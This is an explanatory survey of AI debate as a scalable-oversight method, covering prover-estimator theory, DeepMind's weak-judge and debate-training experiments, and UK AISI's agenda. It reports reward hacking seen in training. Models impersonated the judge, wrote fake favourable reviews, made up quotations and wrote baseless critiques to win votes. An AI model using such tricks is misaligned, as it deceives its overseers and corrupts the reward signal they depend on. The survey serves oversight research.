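The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write everything out. If the contract's flaw lies in how two clauses interact, asking about every pair takes 499,500 judgements. If it involves three clauses, asking about every group of three takes about 166 million. The judge still puts only one question to a person, but Alice has to write all the answers and Bob has to check them. An experienced lawyer would have a good idea of which clauses to compare, so they wouldn't work like this.

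In his 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen added such expertise to the model as a second oracle, alongside the human one. This oracle represents the debaters' own shortcuts. Its possible answers are yes, no and "I don't know", and it can settle some questions that people can't judge directly. Any of its answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

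Say Alice's reasoning uses 1,000 of these shortcuts, and each expands into 1,000 human-sized steps. Writing everything out would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out only the 1,000 shortcuts, and Bob picks one. She expands it into 1,000 steps, and Bob picks one of those for the judge. This takes about 2,000 steps.

Obfuscated arguments remove this saving. If one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, but both debaters would honestly answer "I don't know" when asked about any of them, Bob has to expand them all, which brings the total back to a million steps.

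Brown-Cohen suggested letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can expose her if she lies. This works only if Bob can create questions with a hidden solution, known as a trapdoor, and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

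Bob can easily make some puzzles with a known solution. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into an output that looks random. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives a stated output, Bob can pick an input, compute its output and use that output as the puzzle. But if every puzzle has to use the same fixed output, Bob can't know a solution without solving one first. The trapdoor idea therefore can't work for every kind of question.

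A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy of Alice could say "I don't know". The researchers conceded that this would count against her only if the test questions were provably about as hard as the original ones, and that they didn't know how to formalise that condition usefully. They added that they had a better protocol on the way.

### Prover-estimator debate

That protocol appeared in June 2025. By then Irving had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, while Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at DeepMind. The Scalable Alignment Team had become part of a larger group, the AGI Safety & Alignment Team, which Google DeepMind says grew out of its two earlier alignment teams.

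In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to find the false subclaim. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Bob, the "estimator", only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the "prover", has to show that he is wrong.

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives the probability that the original claim is true. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the result matches her answer.
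2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws a true-or-false value for every subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out what these values imply for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
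5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5.
6. After d splits, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth, and in which direction.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes rise every round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob in a lie gains more than she lost earlier. For example, if the stakes grow by a factor of 4 and there are three splits, Alice's reward for a matching answer is at most 1/256, and the later stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

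#### RSA-2048 again

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs a primality test and gives her claim a probability of zero, so she gets no initial reward. If she had said that it wasn't prime, she would have received the full amount.

She then divides the possible values of the smaller prime factor into four ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. She chooses the ranges so that, as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to contain the factor. Bob says that exactly one of her claims is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. This is consistent with his earlier estimate of zero, because the four claims can't all be true.

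Alice now has to pick a range and say how Bob is wrong about it. If she says that 75% is too low, she will be right three times out of four, when Bob's estimate is 25 points too low. She will be wrong one time out of four, when it is 75 points too high. Her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. She can split the range again, but Bob will then give each smaller range a 93.75% chance of containing no factor, and she still can't tell where he is wrong. She could gain only by locating the factor, which neither debater can do. Bob no longer has to find the flaw to stop her from gaining.

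#### What the theorem guarantees

Soundness holds for any strategy that Alice uses, including obfuscated arguments. For each strategy there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here ρ is the factor by which the stakes grow, and η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. Therefore, the more often Alice answers wrongly, the less she earns.

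This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by correcting them repeatedly until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, and the researchers hope that training will find one.

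Completeness guarantees that an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For this, she has to know the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and her argument has to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one mistake would overturn the claim, and ρ is 50. For a proof in which every step has to hold, ρ is the number of steps.

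The RSA example also shows why Alice needs this condition. Suppose she makes a true claim that depends on four true subclaims. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 75%, just as the honest Bob did with RSA-2048. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from that round. Moving to a subclaim also reduces Bob's error from 100 percentage points to 25. After three splits the error is less than 2 points, and unless the stakes have grown by a factor of about 4 each round, the final reward won't make up for what Alice lost at the start.

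Without stability, the protocol can't distinguish a sound argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this approach because rejecting a true answer makes a system less useful but doesn't reward a lie. They also argued that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on getting many vague judgements exactly right. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if most possible arguments are unstable.

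Training on these rewards should lead to honesty at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (Alice) commits to a strategy and the other (Bob) responds as well as possible. The researchers therefore recommended updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error. Its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, when it should have used the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three theorists from outside DeepMind and the UK institute, found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors of the revised version, dated July 2026, about a year after the incorrect proof was published. The correction left the protocol's basic idea intact.

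### Objections to prover-estimator debate

Barnes, who had run OpenAI's human debates, was one of the first to comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work for other researchers. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading, because it implies that the method avoids obfuscation. The 2026 revision kept the title, though its abstract describes the method only as mitigating the problem.

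Barnes's main objection was about completeness. Jacob Pfau asked why the result didn't change her view, since it showed that obfuscated arguments need only be a problem for completeness. She replied that she had always seen them as a completeness problem. She said that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is an easy way to stop false ones from winning, and that the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look similar. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

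Barnes saw two ways debate could still work. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument if they try. She thought her own human debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol for identifying when debaters understand a subject well enough to find any flaw. Mathematicians, for example, can often quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right.

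Irving agreed with her. He wanted more experiments with people, and datasets built specifically to look for obfuscated arguments, since he thought most later studies had been too weak to detect them. Barnes recommended asking, as her team had done at OpenAI, whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant amount.

When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might have no stable argument, Barnes named any argument in which errors add up, including proofs where every step has to be correct. The researchers suggested having debaters prove such mathematical claims in Lean and keeping debate for questions that rest on uncertain evidence.

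Even then, the evidence may be less independent than it looks. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proved that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence behind it. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes how this can fail if all the evidence shares a flaw. Suppose each of 99 studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is almost never wrong. If they all rely on the same method and are wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many studies there are. Checking any single study won't show whether the errors are independent. The corrected definition of stability allows for errors that occur together, but its guarantee is weaker. With ρ = 4 and a 10% error rate, it guarantees only that the conclusion is wrong at most 40% of the time.

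A reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes they have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, the guarantee would fail. He thought letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context would help keep them equal.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of consistent human bias. If people tend to believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones, Alice can choose subclaims for which the human answers contradict each other. Bob then loses either by disagreeing with people or by being inconsistent. Irving accepted that this was a big issue, because debate speeds up the checking of an enormous tree of human judgements but doesn't correct errors in them. He was particularly worried about using AI to do safety research, because "people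 love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

Some early evidence also suggests that training may not find the strategies in the theorem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied prover-estimator agents trained by gradient-based optimization, the usual method for neural networks. The agents didn't reliably settle on honest play. They either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or ended up in strategies that conveyed no useful information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only describes what happens at equilibrium, but it is a problem for using the protocol in training.

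### A simpler protocol and its limit

The three theorists who corrected the proof also worked with Brown-Cohen on a new protocol that does not use Bob's probability estimates, published in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Li and Xun work at the University of Texas at Austin and Chen at UC Berkeley. Irving was not an author, so DeepMind's work on the theory continued after he left.

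Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, and this time she states which are true. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so if Bob picks one at random, he has at least a 26% chance of choosing a false one. If she says that 50 papers support her, only one of those claims might be false, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. Her argument would exceed the limit, and she would lose without any paper being checked.

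In general, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, this is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer was wrong or her argument failed the rules. Running the debate 300 times would catch a false claim about 99% of the time. If each level has 99 subclaims, the costs compare as follows:

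| Method | Claims that the debaters work through | Questions for people |
|---|---|---|
| People check every claim at the bottom | None | 970,299 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | About 970,000 | 1 |
| 300 debates under the new protocol | At most 89,100 | At most 300 |

The new protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Its soundness result holds for every question, while the older one holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with lying about a few. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in the new protocol, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they ran no experiments.

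The drawback is that the debate has to be run many times, and delicate arguments still lose. Splitting a proof into smaller parts doesn't avoid this. If Alice keeps dividing a 1,024-step proof in half, ρ is only 2, but there are ten levels, so the debaters need about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs, which is as many as the proof has steps.

Li and colleagues proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw reliably in an argument of this kind, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. Using fewer questions would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, or some other change to the model. In classical complexity theory, checkers gain a great deal of power by using the code of the computation they are checking, but nobody has such code for human judgement.

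Bob also has much less to do in the new protocol. He needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument, but he doesn't have to know whether any of her subclaims is true. When the conclusion depends on a majority vote, a short program could do his job by picking papers at random. The protocol is closer to an audit than to the 2018 game, in which a clever opponent found the flaw and explained it to the judge.

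*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) went further and removed the second debater. It showed that a judge can efficiently check a single AI system if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the human answers were wrong. Li and colleagues point out that this requirement is a special case of their stability condition, though the two frameworks differ in other ways. A second debater may therefore be unnecessary for some of the questions that debate can provably handle.

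## DeepMind's experiments, from weak judges to trained debaters

DeepMind's theory left open whether training would find the honest strategies and whether a real judge would follow the arguments. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on the theorems, also took part in two sets of experiments on these questions. In 2024 he and his colleagues had existing models debate in front of weaker judges. In 2026 they trained a model to debate, using the judge's verdicts as its reward.

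### Untrained debaters and weak judges

Two studies outside DeepMind had used hidden-text reading tests like Anthropic's. Michael and colleagues (2023) hired members of New York University's debate team as debaters, and Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges in both studies did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and judges in the second study also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

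Hiding a text from the judge only crudely models the problem of scalable oversight, because a very capable AI system would also reason better than its supervisor. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tried nine tasks. In three, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five others, including school maths, formal logic and very hard science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually less capable. The ninth task used college-level questions with images. The researchers used 128 questions from each task, each with one right and one wrong answer.

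Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Each debate had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. The debaters wrote at the same time in each round. For every turn, the model wrote four drafts and kept the one it rated most persuasive.

The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In direct answering, the judge chose an answer without help. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser assigned to defend one of the answers. Each question came up twice, once with the adviser defending the right answer and once the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

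| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Better | Better for all judges except Gemma 7B |
| Question only | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Question with an image | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

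The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. With so many comparisons, a single p of 0.037 is weak evidence. The most informative judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped these judges little or not at all when no text was hidden from them. Even on the questions where the article was hidden during debates, judges did best when they were given the article to read.

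Consultancy was easy to beat because the adviser defended a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it chose itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with articles, 84% of those without and 71% of those with images. A lone adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right on 84% of the questions without articles, but using its verdicts as reward would reinforce every mistake the model already makes. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some of the right ones.

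The researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other 12 debates were about popular misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited it, much as OpenAI's human debaters had done with "the iceberg".

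Two results were mildly discouraging for training. Extra rounds did not make judges more accurate, although the chance to reply is central to debate. Picking the best of four drafts, which imitates training but takes little compute, made debaters more persuasive without clearly improving the verdicts. Stronger debaters, however, led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, mostly on the tasks with hidden articles.

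The team remained optimistic, since nobody had trained these models to debate or to judge debates. The models' earlier training for honesty may also have made them poor at arguing for wrong answers. These are reasonable explanations for a weak result, but only a training experiment could test them.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play on the same kind of reading test and found that judges became more accurate. But they assigned the debaters their answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment could not show whether training improves a model's own answers, which is the main reason developers would use debate in training.

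### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in the maths experiment whose baseline run learned to impersonate the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already learned from example answers. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. This setup resembles a company using its previous model to help train the next one.

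The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently.
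4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Both can reason privately before they write.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. For each problem, the training program picks one of their two turns at random, so about half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob. The model writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the program raises the probability of the versions that earned more reward. If the turn is Bob's, all of the critiques respond to the same solution.

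This game is simpler than the one from 2018 because Bob doesn't offer his own answer and nobody splits the argument into subclaims. As in the 2018 proposal, a deployed model would give only the opening answer, so Bob's only purpose is to make the reward more accurate. In their blog post, the researchers compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible. They accept that he may lie, as long as Alice's solutions get better.

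The team used the reference answers to measure accuracy but hid them from the judge. In the baseline runs, the judge read Alice's solution with no critique. In one other run, a program rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer, which showed roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

#### Measuring the judge

Because most of Alice's answers are right, a judge who accepts everything can look accurate. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

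(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN is the number of wrong answers rejected, FP is the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN is the number of right answers rejected.

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.58. If Alice then learns to be more persuasive without getting better at maths, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%. But the coefficient drops to 0.24, because the judge now hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training.

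### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 3 | 72.63% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% | Accuracy levelled off |
| Verified answers | 1 | 77.30% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67

or about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments had used the same measure.

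The 45% is a rough estimate because it depends on a single run with verified answers. If that run's peak had been 1.5 points lower, the recovered share would have been about 67%, and if it had been 1.5 points higher, about 34%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, even though an easy problem is easy on every attempt.

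What happened after accuracy peaked matters more than the two-point gain, which would hardly justify the trouble of training this way. To get the baseline's 72.6%, developers would have to stop training at the right moment, which they can identify only if they know the answers. Without known answers, they would see only the reward, which kept rising and so would make the latest version look best. With debate, accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and then held, so training for too long did much less harm.

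The judge's coefficient also stayed stable much longer under debate than in the baseline. The researchers suspect that a judge that stays reliable keeps rewarding better maths rather than better persuasion, but they haven't established the mechanism.

To check for the training cycles that the 2018 paper had warned about, Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training play each other. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first quarter, with no clear cycles. But each version mostly met opponents from shortly before or after it in training, so the test could have missed a slow cycle.

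### What the models learned

In one problem from the baseline run, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters.

Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come next, so she counted only the possible combinations of letters 1 to 7 and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or might type some of the older letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every combination gives 704.

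Alice padded her solution with remarks such as "Correct. Easy win." and with favourable reviews that she attributed to the judge and to Bob, who had no turn in this run. The judge repeated her argument and accepted it.

By 60% of the way through training, the baseline model was impersonating other participants in almost every solution. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Alice had learned to write solutions that made the judge check less. The judge itself hadn't changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

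With debate, Alice stopped impersonating people, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem itself. Early in training, Bob often admitted that a solution was correct, but he rarely did so later. Some of his objections were about steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, which won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

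Bob's arguments could be useful even when they were short. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression, and her answer assumed that a sum could be as low as about 3.62. Bob replied in under 100 words that no suitable numbers give that sum. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and ruled for Bob. In another debate, Bob claimed that a correct solution had mishandled a special case. The judge checked this too and ruled for Alice.

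In most runs, the team instructed Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. In others, they told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Bob learned the same adversarial behaviour under both instructions because the reward was the same. This suggests that a well-worded instruction may not keep a debater honest when its reward favours something else.

#### Tricks transfer better than maths

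The researchers repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. With verified answers, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. With the judge, the difference in reward was smaller. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge can work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. If so, a model might learn to fool its judge from a few exploitable problems and then do it on almost all the others, so removing most of the exploitable problems from the training set might not help much.

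### Weaker judges and misleading debaters

In the main experiment, the judge could solve many of the problems itself. To test a judge that had to rely more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words. They also tried a longer game in which Alice could reply to Bob's critique.

As the judge was weakened, accuracy fell fastest in the baseline, more slowly in the debate with one critique, and slowest in the debate with a reply. With the reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge was without it. The reply did not help the normal judge, which already performed well.

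The arguments were worse than these results suggest. In front of the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The extra turn may have helped because it let her contradict false claims, or because it drew the judge's attention back to the maths. Either way, the debates fell short of the honest exchange hoped for in the 2018 paper.

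The team also instructed Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. She obeyed at first, sometimes clumsily, as when she wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in one solution. Her accuracy started very low but rose during training to about the same peak as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

This happened in the baseline runs as well, so the judge's reward was enough to override the instruction even without an opponent. Debate raised Alice's peak accuracy somewhat and kept the judge reliable for longer. When Bob too was instructed to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

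Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model instructed to deceive can stop as soon as another strategy earns more reward. The experiment didn't test a model that had acquired a lasting goal of its own earlier in training. Such a model might behave well whenever that earned reward, but still keep the goal.

### Variants that failed

One simpler alternative to debate was to show the judge two solutions and let it choose the better one, on the theory that seeing a correct solution would help it spot an incorrect one. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

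The researchers also tried making Alice write short numbered steps that would be easy to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They guess that the model put effort into formatting that could have gone into the maths. This matters for debate theory because recursive protocols also require debaters to break their reasoning into small pieces. Nobody has shown that a model can learn to do this without getting worse at solving problems.

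In preliminary tests, neither allowing draws nor keeping the critic fixed improved on the baseline. The researchers consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice, probably because she can learn the habits of a fixed critic just as she can learn those of a fixed judge.

They also investigated why Bob stopped improving so early. They kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the reference answers in two ways. When they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was correct, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So Bob could often recognise a wrong answer but not persuade the judge. The judge may be too hard to persuade, or its votes may be too noisy for him to learn from.

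OpenAI's self-critiquing models had a similar gap between the flaws they seemed to detect and the flaws they pointed out. In this experiment, though, the obstacle may have been the judge's response as much as Bob's ability to explain.

### A critic that wins too easily

The main result depends on the limit on Bob's words. Without it, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think that models trained to debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

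Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes and can attack whatever looks weakest. In moderation this is useful, because it pushes Alice to write very convincing solutions. The 150-word limit on Bob's critique restrains this advantage, but it could also stop him from explaining a subtle error. That length may be enough for a contest problem, but might not be enough for a flaw in a long research paper or a large program.

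Wells and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a similar experiment. They trained one Qwen model to play both roles, using easier maths problems and a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to write harsh, baseless critiques, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, Bob first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in his last turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

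A likely reason Alice improved while the verdicts got worse is that training compares several of her solutions to the same problem. If Bob makes the judge harsher towards all of them, the better ones can still earn more reward than the others. Once Bob wins every time, none of her solutions earns any reward, so she has no signal to learn from. This could also explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

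Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. DeepMind used harder problems and a more capable model. But the studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since in both an unrestricted critic learned to exploit the judge.

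### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested inference-time debate with much newer models than DeepMind had used in 2024. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then assessed the solution for a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, there was no critic and the proposer defended its own solution.

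They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judges who checked, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
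| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because wrong answers that the judge accepts earn reward.

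Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges in the last two rows tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. Developers could still check both conditions inexpensively before starting a training run.

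Further replies added almost nothing beyond the benefit of a single critique, which agrees with DeepMind's 2024 finding that extra rounds made no difference. Gould and colleagues (2026) also found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. On this evidence, a developer might reasonably use an ordinary critic instead of debate.

DeepMind's training results are the main reason to doubt that shortcut. In those experiments, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and a reply helped the weakened judge. Training changes the solutions in ways that get past the critic, so the critic may have to change too. But DeepMind's tests of fixed critics were preliminary, so the question is still open.

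### What it would cost and where it might apply

Debate took longer than the baseline to reach its peak. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only half of each batch improved Alice's solutions, and the two roles may have interfered with each other because they shared one network. Separate networks would avoid that but take twice the memory. Debate also made the software more complicated and the training harder to run. A company would have to take on these difficulties before knowing whether debate helped on the tasks it cared about.

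Contest maths doesn't need a judge, and the team chose it only to measure the errors. Disputes about a proof step are also easier to settle than disputes about whether a report is fair or code will be easy to maintain, where a persuasive but mistaken argument may be much harder to reject.

The maths set-up may have made debate harder in one respect, though, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer and not on her reasoning. Even if Bob found a real flaw in her reasoning, her answer could still be right, so the judge might have to solve the problem to be sure. Bob's criticism would be more useful if the judge ruled on the argument itself.

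None of this tests the obfuscated arguments that had stopped OpenAI's researchers, because the solutions were short enough for the judge to read in full and a good critic can usually find the step that led to a wrong final answer.

In their post, the researchers say they want to move on to tasks without checkable answers and measure progress against a stronger model's verdicts. They expect companies to rely more on AI judges as tasks grow too long for people to review. People would then write the rules of the debate and audit samples of the results, a much smaller role than the 2018 proposal gave them. The researchers also worry that rewarding a model for cheating on ordinary tasks could teach it to cheat more generally, and they see preventing this as debate's main contribution to safety.

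Irving did not co-author either DeepMind study. Kenton, Noah Siegel, Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah worked on both, so the move from inference-time debate to training did not depend on Irving staying at the company. Harri Edwards, who co-authored OpenAI's prover-verifier paper, also worked on the training study and left DeepMind before it was published.

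## The UK AI Security Institute's debate programme

In April 2024, Irving left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He gave two main reasons for the move, neither specific to debate. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, so governments needed a clear view of the risks and companies needed help to coordinate. He also thought senior technical people working close to policy were even scarcer than those in company safety teams. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice. He had also been uneasy working in companies, because the same research could make AI safer and speed up its development.

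At that time the institute mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities. Irving asked what he would do there if others were already covering that. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

With this move, debate's most persistent advocate left the companies that train frontier models. At the institute he could develop theory, test existing models, fund outside researchers and set out what evidence a company should provide, but he could not use debate to train a frontier model.

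### The May 2025 agenda

UK AISI published its Alignment Team's research agenda in May 2025. The team planned to write a safety case for a promising training method as if the method worked, mark every step that nobody could yet defend, and turn those gaps into problems that specialists could solve without knowing the whole plan. Pfau (2025) had described this approach the month before in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. The team believed that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

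The team started with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm depend on deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous and let it do other safety research without fearing sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general, and several research programmes, including debate, were already aiming at something close to it.

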